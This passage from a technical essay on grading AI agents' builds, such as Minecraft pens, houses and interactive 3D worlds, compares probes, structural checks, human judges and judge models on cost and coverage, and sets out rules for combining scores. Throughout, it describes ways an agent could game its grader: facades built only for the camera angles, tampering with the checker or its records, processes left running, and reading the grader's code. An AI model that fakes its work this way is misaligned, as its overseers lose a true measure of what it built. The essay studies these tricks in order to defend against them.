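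Another defence is to rebuild the artifact in a separate workspace, as Lin and colleagues do, so that anything the agent left running, or any setting it changed, can't affect the measurements. In Minecraft, the grader could copy the blocks into a clean world with standard settings. But a sound artifact may depend on its surroundings. For example, a pen may use the wall of a neighbouring house as its fourth side, and a copy without that wall will have a gap. The grader should copy a wide margin of land around the build and first try the process on a pen known to work.

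The agent should also have no access to the grader's code while it builds. Frontier3DBench withholds its evaluation files and scores and disables general network access. Choubey and colleagues run their hidden graders on a service the agent cannot reach. These measures take extra engineering, and disabling network access also prevents honest agents from using online documentation and tutorials.

Graders can also look for weaknesses before any agent does. Choubey and colleagues built pages to score well on one measure without being good. They rejected any measure that, in more than 20% of comparisons, scored such a page above one that experts liked. Each measure also had to match expert judgments, detect planted faults and give stable results. Only 7 of the 16 measures passed all the tests. A grader could test a judge of agent-built houses the same way, by showing it a few facades with no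 house behind them.

This takes a lot of expert time. The researchers calculate that estimating agreement to within five percentage points takes about 385 pairs of pages for each quality, but had only 240 pairs in total. Rejecting a measure can also remove a safeguard. A page can score well for consistent spacing by making every gap the same size. A second measure, which checks whether related items are close together, was meant to counter this. The spacing measure passed the tests and the second did not, so only the spacing measure was included in the training score.

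To catch problems during training, they compare the judge models' scores with scores from experts or a judge model not used in training. If the training judges' scores keep rising while the other scores stay flat, they pause that type of task until a person has reviewed it. With these precautions, training against judges improved the model's pages. On types of task the model had not trained on, experts preferred its pages to the untrained model's in 60% of comparisons. But its pages became slightly more alike, probably because the training score favoured the judges' average taste and did not measure originality.

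### What a fake costs

No defence makes faking impossible, but many make it more work. If a fake takes as much work as the real object, the builder gains nothing by faking. For example, a house seven blocks square with walls four blocks high and a flat roof on top takes 145 blocks, 96 for the walls and 49 for the roof, counting doors and windows as ordinary blocks.

| Pictures the grader takes | Blocks a facade needs | Share of the full house |
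|---|---|---|
| From the front, at eye level | 35 | 24% |
| From one front corner, at eye level | 65 | 45% |
| From all four sides and from above | 145 | 100% |

With all five pictures, the builder can't skip any of the outside of the house. The pictures are strong evidence for requirements about how the outside looks, because a house that matches the village's style from every angle has to be built in that style. But they wouldn't reveal that a door doesn't open or that the interior is full of dirt, and fixing these problems takes extra work that wouldn't improve the grade.

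A probe is a strong test when the easiest way to pass it is to build the mechanism. A barrier that keeps cows in from any starting square, in repeated trials, is a working cow fence, whatever it looks like. To light 32 lamps at the required ticks after any button press, a builder has to make a circuit that carries the signal with the right delays.

Probes are weaker when they use a few fixed tests to cover many possible uses. For example, a door with a four-lever lock should open for only one of the 16 lever settings. If the grader tries only the correct setting, a door that is always open passes. If the grader also tries one wrong setting, chosen at random, that door fails. A door wired to just one of the levers opens for 7 of the 15 wrong settings, so it fails the added test 47% of the time. A door wired to three levers opens for only one wrong setting and fails 7% of the time, but its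 builder has already done most of the wiring. If the grader tries all 16 settings, only a working lock passes.

How much work the real object takes also depends on the builder's skill. The best model in the lamp tests built a working device in 26% of its attempts, or about one success every 3.8 attempts. For that model, a fake that passed every time would take less work than a real device, even if the fake took three times as much work as one honest attempt. As builders improve, faking saves them less work, unless they get better at faking just as quickly.

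These comparisons assume that the builder can pass only by changing the artifact. If the builder can also alter the checker or the checker's records, it can pass however hard the probe is, so the grader should secure the workspace before making the probe harder.

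## Comparing cost and coverage

Each grading method has a fixed cost and a cost per artifact. The fixed cost, F, covers preparing the method for a task, such as writing a probe or a judging form and validating it on artifacts with known verdicts. The cost per artifact, c, is mostly people's time, computer time and fees for a judge model. Grading n artifacts therefore costs F + cn. Probes usually have a higher F and a lower c than human judges.

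### What human judges cost

The BASALT judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or about 5.4 minutes each. Milani and colleagues also give an average of 5.12 minutes, which doesn't quite match those totals. Judges took an average of 320 seconds to compare pens and 375 seconds to compare houses, but individual times varied widely.

The organizers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, aiming for $15 an hour. The workers finished in about a third of that time, so they earned about $44 an hour. Collecting the comparisons cost $14,849 in total, or $4.87 each, including bonuses for workers who helped fix problems with the form. A short trial with a few workers would have shown the organizers how long a comparison took before they set the pay.

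Each video may appear in several comparisons, so one comparison is not equivalent to one graded artifact. The benchmark specifies 11 test worlds for the pen task. If each of the 17 players built one pen in each world, there were 187 pens, and the 81 hours that judges spent on them come to 26 minutes per pen. The figure of 5.4 minutes suits grading in which one person examines each pen once and fills out a form of similar length.

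### When a probe pays for itself

Suppose a probe takes 8 hours to write and then needs an average of 0.4 minutes of a person's time per artifact, perhaps because one artifact in 25 gives an inconclusive result that takes ten minutes to sort out. Human judging takes 5.4 minutes per artifact and needs no preparation. The probe saves 5 minutes per artifact, so it makes up for the 480 minutes spent writing it after 480/5 = 96 artifacts, when both methods have taken about 8.6 hours. For larger batches, the probe takes less time overall.

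In general, the break-even number is

n = (F_probe − F_human) / (c_human − c_probe).

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it describes.

| Change to the assumptions | Artifacts needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Validating the probe takes another 8 hours | 192 |
| Preparing the human judges takes 2 hours | 72 |
| Each artifact needs 26 minutes of human judging | 19 |
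| An AI model writes the probe and a person reviews it for 2 hours | 24 |
| An AI model writes the probe and a person spends 5 hours reviewing and validating it | 60 |
| A person tests each artifact by hand in 3 minutes | 185 |

A probe isn't worth writing for a one-off house. Instead of judging the house from a picture, a person can test it without code in a few minutes by loading the world, walking through the door and looking up at the roof. A pen is harder to test by hand because a leak may take many ten-minute trials to show, though the person can start several copies and come back later.

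The number of artifacts per task matters more than the total. With 200 houses for a single instruction, the probe takes 9.3 hours and human judging takes 18. If the 200 artifacts are spread over 20 tasks, each with its own 8-hour probe, the probes take 161 hours and human judging still takes 18. At 8 hours per probe, one person would need more than 13 years of full-time work to cover the 3,452 tasks that Zheng and colleagues collected.

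Probes take less time to write when they share code. For example, a routine that walks a character through a door works for houses, barns and shops. If the first of the 20 probes takes 8 hours to write and each of the others takes one, the full set takes 27 hours and breaks even at 324 artifacts, or about 16 per task.

The 3D benchmarks have few artifacts per task. LMBuild has 30 versions of each object, one from each system, and Frontier3DBench has 11 versions of each world. Both are well below 96, so a separate 8-hour probe for each task would take more labour than it saved. Liu and colleagues instead list functional attributes and movements for each object, about nine on average, and evaluate all the objects with the same framework. Lin and colleagues also use a common set of tests for mechanisms, and mention task-specific probes only for their Minecraft world.

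The cost of building artifacts also limits how many there are to grade. Liu and colleagues found that even a simple object with fewer than 20 parts could take an agent more than 50 interactions. They prepared 2,549 objects but ran only 200 because of their budget. When fewer artifacts are built, a grader has fewer over which to spread the cost of a probe.

### Probes written by AI models

An AI model can write a probe in minutes, so most of the upfront work becomes reviewing it. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the starting conditions for their Minecraft tasks, such as the player's inventory and nearby animals. The model then reread its output, and a simulator ran the commands and returned any errors for the model to fix.

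One of their examples shows why the second reading was necessary. For the task of hunting a sheep, the model had supplied only cows. The simulator would have accepted this, because the command that creates a cow is valid. A probe could have the same fault, since code that releases chickens into a pen meant for cows will still run without an error and return a verdict.

A human reviewer should spend most of the review time checking whether the probe tests the right requirement, since a test run will reveal most code that doesn't work. Faster code generation doesn't shorten validation. If validation takes three hours and review takes two, the break-even number cannot fall below 60, however fast the code is generated.

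### What a judge model costs

Judge models have made appearance-based grading much cheaper. Providers charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. *MobileGym* (2026), which presents a simulator for agents that operate phones, estimates the cost of using a judge model. One judgment, including screenshots, used about 29,800 input tokens and 924 output tokens. For a test of 256 tasks, that comes to about $23 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and $2.60 with Qwen3.6-Plus.

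Frontier3DBench uses a more expensive judge, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's information page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, and a price table for chat models from OpenAI lists $50 per million output tokens. The same table lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 for input and $10 for output. If both models used as many tokens as the phone judgments, the costs would compare as follows.

| Judge | Approximate cost of one judgment |
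|---|---|
| BASALT worker | $4.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.07 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | $0.01 |

These are rough figures for grading a house. Seven pictures may need fewer tokens than a series of phone screenshots, and a long video may need more. Models also count image tokens differently, and a model that reasons at length produces more output. Zheng and colleagues measured cost and speed directly on 30 samples and found GPT-4o 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human raters, but that model dates from 2024.

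A probe is hard to justify on price when the alternative is a judge model. If the grader's time costs $60 an hour, the 8-hour probe costs $480 to write, and its 0.4 minutes of attention per artifact cost another 40 cents. Astra charges 34 cents to judge a pen, so the probe never becomes cheaper. Even if it ran unattended on a free computer, it would have to grade about 1,400 pens to recover the $480.

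A judge model also requires a fixed amount of setup time. Suppose writing the rubric and choosing camera positions takes two hours, and people judge 60 artifacts to check the model's verdicts. At 5.4 minutes per artifact, the check takes 5.4 hours, for a total of 7.4 hours. A grader who skips the check saves most of that time but doesn't know how often the judge is wrong.

Using a model as the judge becomes expensive in training, which requires many judgments. *MobileGym* puts the cost of judging one training step of 96 attempts with GPT-5.4 at about $8.50. A thousand such steps would cost about $8,500, far more than writing the probe.

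Running the artifacts may cost more than either. *MobileGym* cites the earlier project GUI-Genesis, where 12,000 attempts on rented devices cost about $28,000. The devices cost 17 cents a minute and each judgment half a cent, so judging accounted for only $60. At that rental price, the 29 ten-minute trials for one sound pen would cost $49, ten times as much as a human comparison. Running the trials on the grader's own computer would be much cheaper, and a flood fill could first reject pens with an obvious gap.

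Published benchmark costs may leave out grading. Lin and colleagues report average costs from $0.27 to $21.17 per task, depending on the builder, but these cover only the model fees for the final successful building attempt. They exclude judging, tools and computers, although each agent building an interactive world had a workspace with eight processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and a graphics processor. At the estimated 34 cents, one judgment would cost more than building with the cheapest model, but less than 2% as much as building with the most expensive.

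### What each method can detect

Price is only useful for comparing methods that find the same faults. The table below covers six faults in a village house, assuming that the judges receive pictures of the outside and one of the inside, and that the grader has a copy of the world from before the agent started.

| Fault | Human judge | Judge model | Structural check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
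| Dirt behind the door blocks the way in | If a picture shows the dirt | If a picture shows the dirt | Yes, by searching for a route | Yes, by walking in |
| The roof leaks | If a picture shows the hole | If a picture shows the hole, but may overlook it | Yes, by looking for a block above each floor square | Yes, where it rains |
| The style is wrong | Yes | Yes, with reference pictures | Partly, by comparing block types | No |
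| A neighbouring house is damaged | If the pictures include the damage | If the pictures include the damage | Yes, by comparing the two copies | No |
| There is no light inside | If the picture is taken at night | If the picture is taken at night | Yes, by reading stored light levels | Yes, by setting the time to night |
| The proportions are ugly | Yes | Usually | No | No |

Each "yes" in the last two columns requires its own code, whereas one set of pictures is enough for a judge's whole column. A structural check is the best choice for the roof. A probe could turn on the rain with a single command, but it doesn't rain in a Minecraft desert, so a desert house with no roof would pass.

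When lighting is graded from a picture, the conditions under which the picture is taken matter as much as the judge. Daylight through a window can make an unlit room look adequately lit. A leftover game setting can have the same effect. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the starting commands for a fight at night give the player night vision, which would make a dark house look bright in a picture.

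Human judges and judge models have similar entries in the table, but a person can often inspect the same artifact more thoroughly. *3D-DefectBench* (2026), which tests judge models on nine kinds of defect in generated 3D objects, notes that people can rotate an object and zoom in, whereas the model receives a representation someone has prepared. A person with access to the saved world can therefore check the far side of the roof for a hole.

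Judge models may also be too lenient about small flaws. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a study of generated images, a judge model was a reliable substitute for people in rating how well an image followed its instruction and how attractive it was, but it penalized defects such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts too lightly. Although the study didn't cover buildings, its results suggest that a judge model would be more reliable on the proportions of a house than on a missing roof block.

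There is weaker evidence of a similar problem with function. *ScenePilot* (2026) compares a judge model's scores for computer-generated rooms with people's scores. The scores agreed closely on layout and less closely on functional completeness. However, the comparison uses average scores for only three methods, and people rated two of them nearly the same on functional completeness, so a small disagreement could change the result a lot.

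### Breadth and depth

Suppose each of the six kinds of fault occurs in 10 of 100 houses, for 60 faults in all. A judge who notices 60% of each kind finds 36. A door probe that works correctly finds all 10 blocked doors and none of the other 50 faults. The judge finds more than three times as many faults as the probe but misses four blocked doors, each of which makes a house impossible to enter.

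A probe tests only the function its author chose. The door probe tests the entrance thoroughly but nothing else, so a house with no roof can pass. Each additional function needs its own probe, so a grader with a limited budget has to decide which functions matter most.

Appearance-based grading covers many properties at once, but judges can assess each one only as far as the pictures show it. It also covers only what judges are asked about, and the BASALT house form had no questions about the door or the roof. Adding a question takes a few seconds of a judge's time, much less than another probe, but it doesn't help judges see hidden faults.

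### Choosing a method

For a handful of artifacts, a person should inspect them and try out their functions by hand. This takes a few minutes, gives evidence of both appearance and function, and lets the person investigate anything that looks suspicious.

When there are many tasks and only a few artifacts for each, a judge model is usually the best value. Shared probes are still worth writing for functions that recur across tasks, such as doors and enclosures.

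With hundreds of artifacts for the same task, the fixed time spent writing a probe becomes small per artifact. For 500 pens, the 8 hours of writing come to about one minute per pen. The grader still needs a judge for the requirements about appearance.

Counting the harm from false passes can justify a probe much sooner. In the earlier invented example of 100 pens, the probe made 26 fewer false passes than the judge model and 3 more false fails. Suppose someone spends 30 minutes catching the cows and mending the fence after each false pass, and 5 minutes taking a second look after each false fail. The probe then saves 765 minutes per 100 pens, or 725 after subtracting the 0.4 minutes of attention it needs per pen. At that rate, it makes up for the 8 hours spent on it after about 67 pens, even if the judge model takes no attention at all.

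If a false pass wastes only one minute, the probe saves 11 minutes per 100 pens and uses 40 minutes of attention, so it takes more time than it saves however many pens it tests. A false pass may waste that little when a researcher wants a rough ranking of early agents and nobody will use the pens. Before training an agent on the grades, the researcher should assume a false pass wastes more time, because training can repeat the same fault in every later pen.

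Some artifacts can't be run. Milani and colleagues published their judgments with videos but not saved worlds, so nobody can test those pens by releasing a cow into them without first rebuilding them. A 3D model that is only a surface has no working parts to test. If the grader has the stored blocks but not the right version of the game, a structural check can still find gaps in a fence or a roof. If the grader has only a video, appearance-based grading is the only choice, however many pens there are and however serious an escape would be.

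## Combining the results into a grade

A grader who uses several methods gets several results for each artifact, such as a failed door probe and a high grade for style. Ranking the artifacts requires a rule for combining these results, and the choice of rule can change which artifact ranks first.

### Two houses under four rules

Suppose the grader scores each house from 0 to 1 for looks (L) and for function (F). For function, a working entrance earns 0.6, a dry floor 0.2 and indoor light 0.2. The first house looks good and has a dry floor, but dirt blocks its doorway and it is dark inside, so L = 0.9 and F = 0.2. The second is a plain box made of the wrong kind of wood. It is also dark inside, but it has a working entrance and a dry floor, so L = 0.5 and F = 0.8.

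- **Separate reporting** gives both scores, (L, F). One house ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one.
- **A weighted sum** is wL + (1 − w)F, where w is the weight on looks.
- **A gate** gives no credit for looks unless the essential functions pass. The score is (1 − w)F + gwL, where g is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Here the entrance is essential.
- **A product** is L × F.

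| Rule | Handsome house, blocked door | Plain house, usable | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.80 | Neither |
| Weighted sum, looks 70% | 0.69 | 0.59 | Handsome |
| Weighted sum, looks 50% | 0.55 | 0.65 | Plain |
| Gate, looks 70% | 0.06 | 0.59 | Plain |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.40 | Plain |

The handsome house gets the higher weighted sum whenever appearance counts for more than 60% of the grade. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper on training models with rubrics, calls this effect "compensation", where a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One remedy it describes is to group criteria that must all hold and score the group as a single item.

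The ranking from a weighted sum also depends on how strict each scale is. If a stricter function test halved both function scores, the equally weighted sum would give the handsome house 0.50 and the plain one 0.45, reversing their order. The products would be 0.09 and 0.20 and keep their order, because halving both function scores halves both products.

Multiplying scores can make the combined grade look too low. Three scores of 0.8, for example, multiply to 0.51. A geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, corrects this and gives 0.8. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-generated videos, compares the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) with (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both sets have an ordinary average of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the benchmark raises very low scores to a small minimum. As a result, all scores below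 that minimum count the same.

The grader should combine the scores for each artifact before averaging across artifacts. *Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) scored generated videos of hands doing household tasks by the geometric mean of task completion and physical plausibility. In the human ratings, one model averaged 16.9 out of 100 for completion and 5.2 for physics. The geometric mean of those two averages is 9.4, but when the geometric mean was taken for each video first, the average was only 3.9. Similarly, if an agent builds one beautiful but useless house and one usable but ugly house, averaging first would make it look as if the agent had built houses that were moderately good at both.

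The choice of rule can matter a lot. In *E2A-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on reading financial charts, one model ranked 19th of 20 when the score was a product of four components and 6th when it was their average. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a rubric's criteria and judgments fixed, changed only how it weighted and grouped them, and found no consistent improvement. It concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. Both results are plausible, because the rule matters most for artifacts that are strong on one requirement and weak on another, and no rule can penalize a defect, such as a blocked door, that nobody tested for.

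Reporting the results separately avoids the need for a rule to combine them. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), which describes a system that makes games, reports behaviour tests separately from visual judgments and computes no overall score. This suits readers with different needs, since someone who wants a backdrop for a film may prefer the handsome house. But separate results often don't determine the winner of a contest, and anyone training an agent on them usually needs a single number.

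### The weights in Frontier3DBench

In Frontier3DBench, Lin and colleagues grade interactive worlds with a weighted sum: 0.60 for visual quality, 0.20 for task fidelity, 0.15 for interaction and 0.05 for spatial layout. Task fidelity measures whether the required areas and mechanisms are present and visibly recognizable, not whether the mechanisms work.

| Component | Points out of 100 | Main evidence |
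|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 60 | Judge model |
| Task fidelity | 20 | Judge model |
| Spatial layout | 5 | Measurements of geometry and movement |
| Local mechanisms | 6 | Local probes |
| Motion clearance | 3.75 | Checks for moving parts that cut into others |
| Workflows and states | 5.25 | Workflow probes |

The judge model therefore decides 80% of the score. Workflow checks make up 35% of the interaction part, so a world where no activity can be completed loses at most 5.25 points (0.15 × 0.35 × 100) on those checks. Visual quality is the average of six criteria worth 10 points each, so lighting alone counts nearly twice as much as the workflow checks. A world with perfect visuals and layout could score 85 even if none of its mechanisms worked.

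Lin and colleagues say they give interactive worlds more weight than objects or scenes in the overall score to emphasize combining visual construction, mechanisms and complete activities. They give no reason for the weights within a world's score.

Reasonable arguments support a low weight on workflows. Ten of the 15 tasks ask the agent to reconstruct surroundings from images, so appearance is a large part of the instruction. Half the workflow score depends on completing a whole route, so a world can lose many of its workflow points because of one broken step or one faulty probe. A heavier weight would make a ranking based on only 15 worlds less stable. The rule also gives zero to a submission that fails to run, which acts as a kind of gate.

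The main argument against these weights is that the tasks ask for worlds in which players can carry out connected activities, yet a developer would raise the score more by perfecting the lighting than by making every activity work. The weights also give a lot of importance to grades that the benchmark's study of human raters did not check. For a grader who wants usable worlds, these objections outweigh the arguments in favour.

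GPT-6 Astra has the highest average for visual quality, for layout, and for task fidelity and interaction combined, so it would stay first on the leaderboard however the weights were divided among those three groups. Claude Opus 5.5 would overtake GPT-6.1 Sol for second place if the weight on visual quality fell below about 0.38 and the difference went to task fidelity and interaction in their present proportions. This figure comes from the published averages, and the two models are less than a point apart.

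Lin and colleagues warn that a single score can hide whether an agent failed to match a reference, organize a scene or implement a behaviour. They also publish the component results, so this kind of recalculation is possible.

### An order of work

When the rule includes a gate, the grader can save effort by running the cheapest decisive tests first.

1. Run structural checks on every artifact, including counts and the comparison with the earlier copy of the world.
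2. Run probes on the artifacts that pass.
3. Grade the appearance of those that pass the probes.
4. Have a person examine any artifact on which the methods disagree.

Catching a leaky pen with the flood fill saves up to 29 ten-minute trials. Appearance comes last because a pen that fails an essential function gets no credit for its looks.

Stopping early can hide the grader's mistakes. If the structural check wrongly rejects a sunken pen, the grader never tests it with a cow. The grader should therefore send a random sample of the rejected pens, perhaps one in ten, through the remaining stages.

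In the invented example of 100 pens, stopping after a failed probe can leave more wrong verdicts than running both methods on every pen. The probe passed 4 leaky pens and rejected 6 sound ones. Suppose the judge model's errors are independent of the probe's, and a human reviewer, who is always right, checks every pen on which the two verdicts differ. If the judge grades only the 58 pens that passed the probe, the verdicts differ on 4 of them, and the review catches one leaky pen. That leaves 9 wrong verdicts. If both methods grade all 100 pens, the verdicts differ on about 36, and reviewing those leaves about 3 wrong verdicts. A grader with time for 36 reviews should run both methods on everything. The benefit would be smaller if both methods missed the same faults.

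The judge should grade each artifact without access to the probe results. In *Game-Creation-Agents*, the judge model instead receives the test record and must acknowledge any failed test in its explanation. This makes the judge less likely to overlook a known failure, but it also makes the judge's agreement with the tests weak evidence that the tests were right.

### One pen from start to finish

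An agent has built a seven-block pen beside a village house, using wooden fence for three sides and nether brick for the fourth. Its instruction was the longer wording from MineRL's documentation, plus a clause that the pen should suit the village.

Before seeing any pens, the grader made every requirement essential except the one about style. "Next to a house" means within 10 blocks. The function score is the share of five workflow attempts that succeed, and appearance has a weight of 0.3.

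The structural checks find two cows, no other animals and a gate, with the nearest house 3 blocks away. Nothing is missing from the village, and the recording shows no attacks on villagers. The two kinds of fence do not connect, which leaves a 0.75-block gap at each end of the brick side. The program reports that the pen is closed for adult cows, which are too wide for the gaps, but that a calf could fit through.

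The pen then goes through 29 trials of 12,000 ticks, and no cow escapes. A player character walks in and out through the gate without jumping. In four of the five workflow attempts, the player leads two cows in, returns later to feed them and leaves without losing any. In the fifth, a cow follows the player's wheat out of the gate.

The judge model gives the pen 2 out of 4 for style because the dark brick clashes with the village. Its answer to the open question at the end of the rubric is that animals could escape through the gaps. This conflicts with the other results, so a person loads a copy of the world, stands outside each gap with wheat and tries to lure the cows through. The cows press against the posts but cannot get out.

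| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least two animals of one kind and no others | Stored data | Pass: two cows |
| Animals stay in | Flood fill, 29 trials and human review | Pass: no escapes; 95% upper bound of 9.8% per ten minutes |
| Players can use the gate | Player-character probe | Pass in both directions |
| Next to a house | Stored data | Pass: 3 blocks away |
| No harm to the village | Before-and-after comparison and recording | Pass |
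| Whole activity works | Workflow probe | 4 of 5 attempts (0.80) |
| Suits the village | Judge model | 2 out of 4 (0.50) |
| **Combined score** | **0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50** | **0.71** |

The final report should also say that the judge suspected a leak and explain how the reviewer ruled it out. The gaps do not affect the grade, because the instruction does not mention calves, but an owner who plans to breed the cows needs to know about the gaps. The report should list the game version and the values the grader chose, such as the 10 minutes and the 10 blocks.

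### Partial credit

Partial credit is more useful for measuring an agent's progress than for deciding whether to accept a pen it built. A pen with one side missing won't hold cows, so its owner can't use it, but a developer might still want to know that the agent can build three sides.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for conversations, argues that a gate would "equate one miss with twenty" and lose information about what went wrong. It uses gates only for core conclusions that are either right or wrong. For the rest, it reports both the weighted share of items that are correct and a strict score that requires all of them to be correct. A pen that meets four of five equally weighted requirements would score 0.8 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A pen that meets only one would score 0.2 and 0.

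How the grader divides a requirement also affects the score. Bai and colleagues split each criterion's score equally among its items, and an item earns its share only if it passes all its tests. Within a criterion, a gate with ten tests therefore counts as much as a fence with two.

Some gating rules are less strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the content score to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. A pen with a slightly awkward gate could therefore still earn credit for looks, but not if it were also slightly too far from the house. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which grades agents that edit slides, limits the penalty for failing non-critical criteria to 0.3 and gives partial credit for critical ones. In its example, an agent earned partial credit for adding the right circle to a diagram even though it put the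 circle in the wrong place.

Partial credit needs limits when a builder could earn it without making anything usable. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a task in which an agent programs a cutting machine. If the tool collides with something or gouges the material, the agent scores zero, however closely the simulated part matches the reference. The benchmark uses pass/fail conditions like this to keep superficially similar work from earning points.

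### When one faulty probe decides the grade

With a gate, one faulty probe can outweigh all the other evidence. If the door probe wrongly failed the plain house, the house's weighted sum, with looks at 70%, would fall from 0.59 to 0.41, but its score under the gate would fall to 0.06. The risk grows with the number of gates. If a house has to pass five essential probes, and each independently rejects 5% of sound houses, 23% of sound houses will fail at least one.

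A weighted sum leaves the error in place and reduces the damage from a false fail only by also reducing the penalty for a door that really is blocked. It is better to use few gates and check each failure before it counts. If a person tries every door that fails the probe and corrects nine out of ten false fails, the error rate per probe drops to 0.5%, and only 2.5% of sound houses fail any of the five. If a probe crashes, the gate should remain undecided until someone repeats the test.

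How much checking a gate needs depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does. *3DCodeFactory* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used gates to select examples for training models that build 3D scenes. To pass, an attempt had to score at least 0.5 on every applicable measure, including appearance and function, and average at least 0.6. In a blind human check of a sample, 87.2% of the rejected attempts were defective, so about one rejection in eight was a mistake. The gates had rejected 91.1% of the defective attempts.

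That was practical because the system could make up to six attempts at each task. A model trained on the filtered examples scored 70.1 on a test of scene building, compared with 63.9 for the same model trained on unfiltered attempts. If an agent builds only one house and it fails because of a faulty probe, there is no other attempt to use instead. When there is only one attempt, a person should confirm every failure at a gate, and the grader should keep the separate scores so that anyone can recalculate the grade if the probe turns out to be wrong.
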